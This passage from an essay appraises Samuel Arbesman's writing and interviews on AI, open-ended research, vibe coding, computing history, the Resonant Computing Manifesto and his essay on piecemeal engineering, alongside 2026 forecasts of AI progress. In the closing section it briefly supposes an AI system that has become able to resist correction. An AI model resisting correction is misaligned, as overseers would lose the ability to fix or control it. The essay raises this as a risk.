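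Arbesman came closest to challenging Stanley when he said that researchers can't just play with anything. Even Xerox PARC, the laboratory that pioneered much of personal computing in the 1970s, had the vague overall aim of building the office of the future. Stanley agreed and called "anything goes" a straw man. He said that a laboratory needs constraints, and that one working on AI should refuse to support finger painting unless somebody can explain how it relates to AI. Without constraints, its work would be random search, which he considers useless.

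But "the office of the future" sounds more like a loose objective than a constraint. It describes roughly what PARC's researchers were supposed to build, whereas a ban on finger painting only rules out one activity. If PARC is a model for the kind of laboratory Stanley wants, objectives are acceptable if they are vague enough, and he and his critics disagree about how vague they should be.

Constraints also do little to answer the objection that undirected search is expensive and may produce what people need too late. A government that wants a vaccine within a year can't just pay scientists to follow their curiosity. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years might say the same about research on controlling it. Stanley and Arbesman don't discuss urgent problems, and Stanley concedes that radical bets often have to be pursued a long way before they produce results. His nearest reply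 is a sensible recommendation, much more modest than the title of his book, that companies protect one group for open-ended work and leave everyone else free to pursue targets.

The vaccine example also partly supports him. The companies that produced mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 had a clear objective, but they relied on earlier research that had struggled for years to attract funding. Ziyaee's account of his own company fits this pattern. He thought he could run it like the Apollo programme because cheap computing and large simulated worlds had become available within the previous five years. A directed programme seems to work best when other people have already done the open-ended research.

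An open-ended AI would also be hard to test. Arbesman's usual remedy for systems that nobody understands is to test them, but testers need some idea of what a system ought to do. A system designed to keep producing things nobody has thought of would soon move beyond what its testers had checked. Arbesman ended the interview by calling Stanley's vision "very optimistic and exciting". He had asked Webb whether playful inventors were avoiding the dangers of AI, and he could usefully have asked Stanley the same question.

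### Artbreeder and HyperCard

Joel Simon, the guest on 18 March 2026, has built a small and fairly safe system in the same spirit. On his website Artbreeder, which borrows from biology, people explore AI-generated images by combining them and choosing which offspring to develop further. The users decide what is interesting, and a bad picture harms nobody. He and Arbesman discussed Simon's essay "Beyond Slop", named for the mass of careless material people now make with AI, and the need for tools that expand self-expression instead of limiting it. Although an AI draws the pictures in both cases, someone who spends an evening breeding images makes hundreds of choices, far more than someone who types one line and accepts the first picture.

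Paul Rony, who founded the French software company Kosmik, talked to Arbesman three weeks later about old computers and how programming has changed. They also discussed HyperCard, which Apple released in 1987 and which many designers of tools for thought (software meant to help people think, learn and create) still admire. It let people with no training in programming build their own software out of linked cards. They could usually read the short, English-like script behind a button and change a word to see what happened. Vibe coding also lets untrained people build their own software, and it can produce far more powerful programs, but those who open the code may find thousands of lines that are much harder to learn from.

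## 2025 and 2026: personal software, computing history and the case against AI utopias

Arbesman's liking for old programs such as HyperCard is part of a larger project. In *The Humanistic Computation Project* (2025), a page he added to his website that January, he argues that computing is a liberal art as well as a branch of engineering, because it bears on language, the nature of life and how people think. Most of the page is a reading list. A few items concern AI, including a programmer's essay on the "waning days" of his craft, but history, philosophy and fiction take up far more of the list. Arbesman told subscribers about the list in a newsletter post with the same title as the page, to prepare them for *The Magic of Code*, which came out in June.

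Lux Capital's *Samuel Arbesman on his new book, The Magic of Code* describes the book's aim as bringing "the human back into the machine". In *From DNA to Star Trek* (2025), from the venture capital firm Aleph's podcast Invested, Arbesman explains how AI fits this aim by retelling a story from the Talmud that he also uses in the book. God transports Moses far into the future, to the back row of Rabbi Akiva's classroom, where Moses is dismayed that he can't follow the lesson. He calms down when Akiva says the teaching came from Moses at Sinai. Arbesman thinks programmers should regard vibe coding in the same way. He doesn't program as Steve Wozniak did at Apple in the 1970s, and later programmers won't work as he does, but they all belong to one tradition of turning ideas into software.

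The story may well comfort a programmer who feels left behind, but it understates the change. Programmers who gave up binary for modern languages still had to state exactly what the machine should do, and another program translated their instructions by fixed rules. Someone who vibe codes leaves the model many decisions about what the machine should do.

The book also compares open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, with ancient myths. Greek myths had no single correct version because each community changed them in the retelling. Unix, an operating system, has survived in many versions for most of the history of computing because people kept changing and maintaining it. Without such a community, Arbesman says, a program is "kind of dead". This is a problem for the software he recommended a year later, which people would make for themselves and their families, because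 it would have no wider community to maintain it.

### Why he looks to the past

In *Building a Historical Sense in Computing*, a newsletter post from October 2025, Arbesman says that anyone thinking about the future of computing needs to know how much of the present came about by chance and how long inventions take to become everyday tools. He includes some examples for fun, such as the fact that the whole world had 53 kilobytes of high-speed random-access memory in March 1953.

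He also quotes the designer Bill Buxton's "long nose" rule, according to which a technology that will have a significant impact within five years is already at least 15 years old. Arbesman wonders whether this is still true. LLMs fit the rule if their history starts with the neural networks of the 1950s, but not if it starts with the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them. The transformer dates from 2017, only five years before ChatGPT, so a forecaster could have used the rule either to expect ChatGPT or to dismiss it, depending on the starting point.

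Arbesman devoted his post of 14 April 2026 to the People's Computer Company, which he called "more relevant now than ever". Despite its name, it was a newsletter and a centre in Menlo Park, California. Its founders described it as a "place to play with computers", according to Stanford's catalogue entry, *People's Computer Company*. The first issue, from October 1972, carried the complaint that computers were "mostly used against people instead of for people", according to Hackaday's *Perusing the Peoples Computing Company* (2021). Also in April 2026, Arbesman discussed the complaint on Infinite Loops, in O'Shaughnessy's *Why the Future Belongs to Curious People*. He was struck by how current it sounds, although it came before personal computers.

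The complaint came back after people got personal computers, this time about services that run on companies' computers. Someone in 1972 might reasonably have expected personal computers to solve the problem, since people who own a machine can decide what it does. But a person using a chatbot is in roughly the same position as someone at a terminal in 1972, typing to a large computer that somebody else owns.

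Arbesman also thinks old research contains discoveries that nobody has noticed. In the mid-1980s the information scientist Don Swanson pointed out that one paper might show that A implies B and another that B implies C, but if nobody has read both, nobody will conclude that A implies C. Swanson looked for such pairs by searching a medical database for keywords, and published some of his findings in medical journals, although he had no medical training. Arbesman expects AI to do this far better, partly because it can recognise the same idea in two fields that use different jargon. This is one of his most concrete suggestions for using AI in science, and it seems a good one, though somebody would still have to test each link. In medicine "A implies B" often means only that A tends to accompany B in some patients, so even if both papers are right, A may well not accompany C.

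His third historical interest is simulation toys, such as SimCity, which let people play with a simplified miniature world. In *Microcosm Industries* (May 2026), he announces a website listing them and writes that they are easier to build than ever, partly because of AI coding. He has his students at Case Western play SimCity 2000. The game reacts to their decisions in ways they don't expect, which is good practice for dealing with complex systems, even though it isn't an accurate model of a city.

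A reader objected under the post that Cities: Skylines, a more recent game of this kind, "hard-codes too many assumptions" to help with any question he has about cities. Arbesman had said something similar about SimCity on Aleph's podcast, where he wanted to let players change the model its designer, Will Wright, had given them, and wished for a HyperCard for simulation. AI coding could make that possible, though a player who asks an LLM for a new model of a city also gets assumptions she didn't choose.

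### Evolution, revolution and open minds

Arbesman told Michael Eisenberg, the host of Invested, that he is bad at predictions. In 2012, for example, he thought his first book would appear just as print was ending. When Eisenberg asked whether AI was evolutionary or revolutionary, Arbesman said it was both. He said people can use history to understand AI, but the industrial revolution, which also grew out of earlier trends, still left people unsure for decades how to handle the changes.

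Arbesman expected that if AI automated much of human work, the largest change would be in how people find meaning. He gave the example of Lawrence Lundy-Bryan, an investor who enjoyed writing detailed studies of new technologies. Each study took him 20 or 30 hours, but then an AI research tool became able to do basically the same work in three minutes. When Arbesman told him that his writing about this was very thoughtful, Lundy-Bryan replied that he was having a panic attack in public.

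As in 2023, Arbesman recommended asking what is quintessential to oneself. When Eisenberg asked how beginners would learn a profession if AI did the entry-level work, he said he didn't know. Eisenberg opposes universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Arbesman was sympathetic to it, having grown up with Star Trek, in which nobody has to work to survive. He saw basic income as a stopgap on the way to such a society. It at least addresses how people would pay rent, which his 2023 post had left out.

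On Infinite Loops, Jim O'Shaughnessy described a tweet predicting that AI would make smart people much smarter and everyone else dumber. Arbesman wondered whether open-mindedness might matter more than intelligence. People of any ability may learn faster with AI if they are willing to try it, but those who dismiss it in advance will get nothing from it. But he immediately added that some of the people he knows who are most excited by AI are frantic and busier than ever, and he doubted that this was enriching their lives.

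Arbesman offered the idea as a guess, without evidence, and it ignores how much the user already knows. O'Shaughnessy had AI play a vicious literary critic while he was writing a novel, and he says it taught him a great deal. When it objected that a character would never say a certain line, he reread the line and agreed. But he had written four books and read a lot of fiction, and a beginner with an equally open mind would find it harder to tell a good objection from a bad one. The idea is also difficult to test. Some people try AI, find that it doesn't help with their work and stop, and if Arbesman counted them as closed-minded, almost no evidence could count against his idea.

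### The Resonant Computing Manifesto

By then, Arbesman had helped write the Resonant Computing Manifesto, a statement of what better software would look like. Alex Komoroske organised the group behind it, according to Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*. The manifesto lists Arbesman among the 15 people who drafted and released it, but does not specify each person's contribution. It went public in December 2025, and Resonant Computing told signatories in a later mailing that their number had continued to grow.

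Komoroske and the other drafters argue that software companies used to have to build for an average user, and that AI now lets software adapt to each person. They propose five principles. Software should be private, so that people control how others use information about them, and dedicated, meaning it works only for its user and has no hidden agenda. It should be plural, with no single company in control of the places where people spend time online. It should also be adaptable to each person's needs and prosocial, helping people to be better neighbours. Arbesman put the general idea more simply on Infinite Loops by quoting a character in the television drama Halt and Catch Fire, who calls the computer "the thing that gets you to the thing".

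In *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good*, the blogger wesleyac (2025) objects that LLMs break two of these principles from the start. Training a base model costs tens of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. Each of them decides what its model learns from and what it refuses to do, so the model doesn't work exclusively for its user. This is a strong objection, because even when people run a model on their own computers, which is possible for some models and helps with privacy, the maker's choices are still in it.

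The objection also shows that the manifesto's aims of making software dedicated and prosocial can conflict. A model that helped its user harass a neighbour would be dedicated but not prosocial. If the drafters want both, they have to accept that software will sometimes refuse its user, and they have to say who decides when.

### "Tikkun Olam, One Prompt at a Time"

Arbesman makes his fullest argument about AI in *Tikkun Olam, One Prompt at a Time*, an essay he wrote with Sara Wolkenfeld, the chief learning officer of Sefaria, which publishes Jewish texts online. Arc had published it by early June 2026. The essay begins with AI optimists' promises of superintelligence, followed by the end of hunger, poverty, disease and even ageing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Arbesman and Wolkenfeld reply that if such promises sound overhyped,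 "that's because they probably are." As evidence, they cite technology companies' earlier promises of connection and a global public square, which were followed by waves of misinformation.

They add that it's good if the promises are overhyped, because people were not made to live constantly expecting perfection. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about whether the promises will come true.

Instead of utopia, they recommend what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted people who try to rebuild society to an ideal plan with people who look for particular evils and fight them. Arbesman had used the distinction on Infinite Loops when O'Shaughnessy called the education system horrible. He preferred to start new institutions alongside the old ones and see which do well, rather than scrap the system. Replacing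 a complex system, he argued, is likely to produce another that is just as complex and less well understood.

Arbesman and Wolkenfeld find the same approach in Judaism. "Tikkun olam", Hebrew for repairing the world, is now mostly a slogan for social justice, but the early rabbis used it for adjustments to laws that were working badly. The essay gives no example, but the Mishnah, the rabbinic code from around the year 200, has a famous one. Biblical law cancelled debts every seventh year to help the poor, but people stopped lending to them as that year approached. The sage Hillel kept the law but let lenders hand their claims over to a court, which could still collect.

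The Arc essay makes a similar point by citing an early rabbinic text, which says that nobody has to finish the work, but nobody is free to give it up. It adds that the Sabbath gives a taste of the World to Come, one-sixtieth of it according to the Talmud, and that nobody has to build the rest. The essay concludes that people should use AI to remove obstacles in their own lives, for example by making apps for their families and communities. It compares these apps to home-cooked meals, an image from Robin Sloan that Matt Webb also uses. A home-cooked meal may be less polished than a restaurant's, but it has the cook's own effort in it.

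Popper supports only part of this. His piecemeal engineer tackles "the greatest and most urgent evils of society", and malaria fits that description much better than a family's shopping list does. A laboratory that uses AI to attack one disease after another is doing piecemeal engineering on a very large scale, even if its founder gives utopian speeches. Popper opposed imposing a plan on a whole society, but Amodei's country of geniuses is mainly a prediction about what machines will be able to do. That prediction could be right even if redesigning society around it would be unwise.

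The essay is also less enthusiastic about a world without scarcity than Arbesman was in 2025. He and Wolkenfeld say they still love Star Trek, but they now list basic income among the fantasies, sprinkled "like pixie dust". Wolkenfeld may account for some of the difference. They write that AI may one day end jobs but not work, because creative labour is part of being human. That seems right, and it is close to what Arbesman told Eisenberg. But they don't discuss the lost wages, which Arbesman also left out in 2023.

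### How much of it is hype?

A few months after the essay appeared, AI produced results that make one of the promises, "a country of geniuses", look much more plausible in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization.

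These proofs don't show that poverty or disease will end. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in a form that a computer could check. A cancer drug takes much longer to check, because doctors have to give it to patients and wait. Poverty is a different problem, since the world already grows enough food for everyone and many people still go hungry. More intelligence might help with distribution, but the people who control the money and the food would have to act on the advice.

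Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will match people in other kinds of work. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction.

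Different definitions can't explain much of that gap, because the earlier date is for what sounds like the harder milestone. Timing may explain some of it, since the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's proofs, and a new poll might well give earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, however, relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single lab, and AI research may be unusually easy for AI to speed up. The later dates now look too late, but 2027 is far from certain.

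Arbesman and Wolkenfeld were therefore too quick to lump all the promises together. Their doubts about a world without hunger or death still seem reasonable, but their doubts about superintelligence look considerably weaker than they did in June. Arbesman's humility might have made him more careful, since calling something "probably overhyped" is also a forecast. Two or three weeks earlier, in the post on simulation toys, he had linked without comment to an article titled "The AI people have been right a lot".

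### Software for four people

The essay also argues that AI lets ordinary people make what they need, but much of the extra code produced with AI seems never to reach anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

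These figures are bad news for companies that hoped to ship far more software, but they don't measure the personal software Arbesman and Wolkenfeld have in mind. A father who makes an app to divide up the chores has no reason to release it, and even if all four members of his family use it every day, it will add next to nothing to any count of downloads. For the same reason, nobody can cite these figures as evidence that families are making such apps. A survey could ask people whether they have made software for their own household and whether they were still using it six months later.

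The second question matters because people eat a meal once but may come to rely on an app. wesleyac would rather adapt a robust, well-documented program to an unusual purpose than use a fragile one made to order, and considers LLMs very bad at documentation and at handling errors. Models have improved since December 2025, so some of that criticism is out of date. But a family's app still has no community to maintain it, and Arbesman himself credits a community with keeping Unix alive. If the father loses interest, his children may be able to ask an AI to repair the app, though they will need the repair to be correct if it holds years of medical records.

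### Mistakes that people can't undo

On Infinite Loops, Arbesman described piecemeal engineering as running experiments, seeing what works and noticing "when things bite back". This approach works when people survive their mistakes and can reverse them. Hillel could repair the law on debts because the courts still had authority over lenders. If a company releases a model that anyone can download and it turns out to be dangerous, the company can't recall the copies. An AI system that had become able to resist correction would be worse, because the people trying to fix it would no longer be in control.

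Small steps can still add up to something that nobody can reverse. On Aleph's podcast, Arbesman gave the example of smartphones, which people adopted very quickly, one purchase at a time, and only later began to see the downsides, especially for children. Each buyer could have returned the phone, but a parent who wants to do without one now has to deal with schools, employers and friends who assume that everybody has one.

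O'Shaughnessy gave fire as a more hopeful example, saying that people came up with fire engines, extinguishers and fire exits instead of banning it. Arbesman pointed out that people have used fire since ancient times, but fire departments go back only a few hundred years. Piecemeal repair eventually worked, but it took most of human history, and people could wait that long because no single fire threatened all of them.

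A careful piecemeal engineer would therefore ask before each step whether people could undo it, and would go more slowly where they couldn't. Arbesman came close to this on Invested when he said people should take stock of what a technology will do before adopting it, though not necessarily pause. He and Wolkenfeld left that advice out of the essay.
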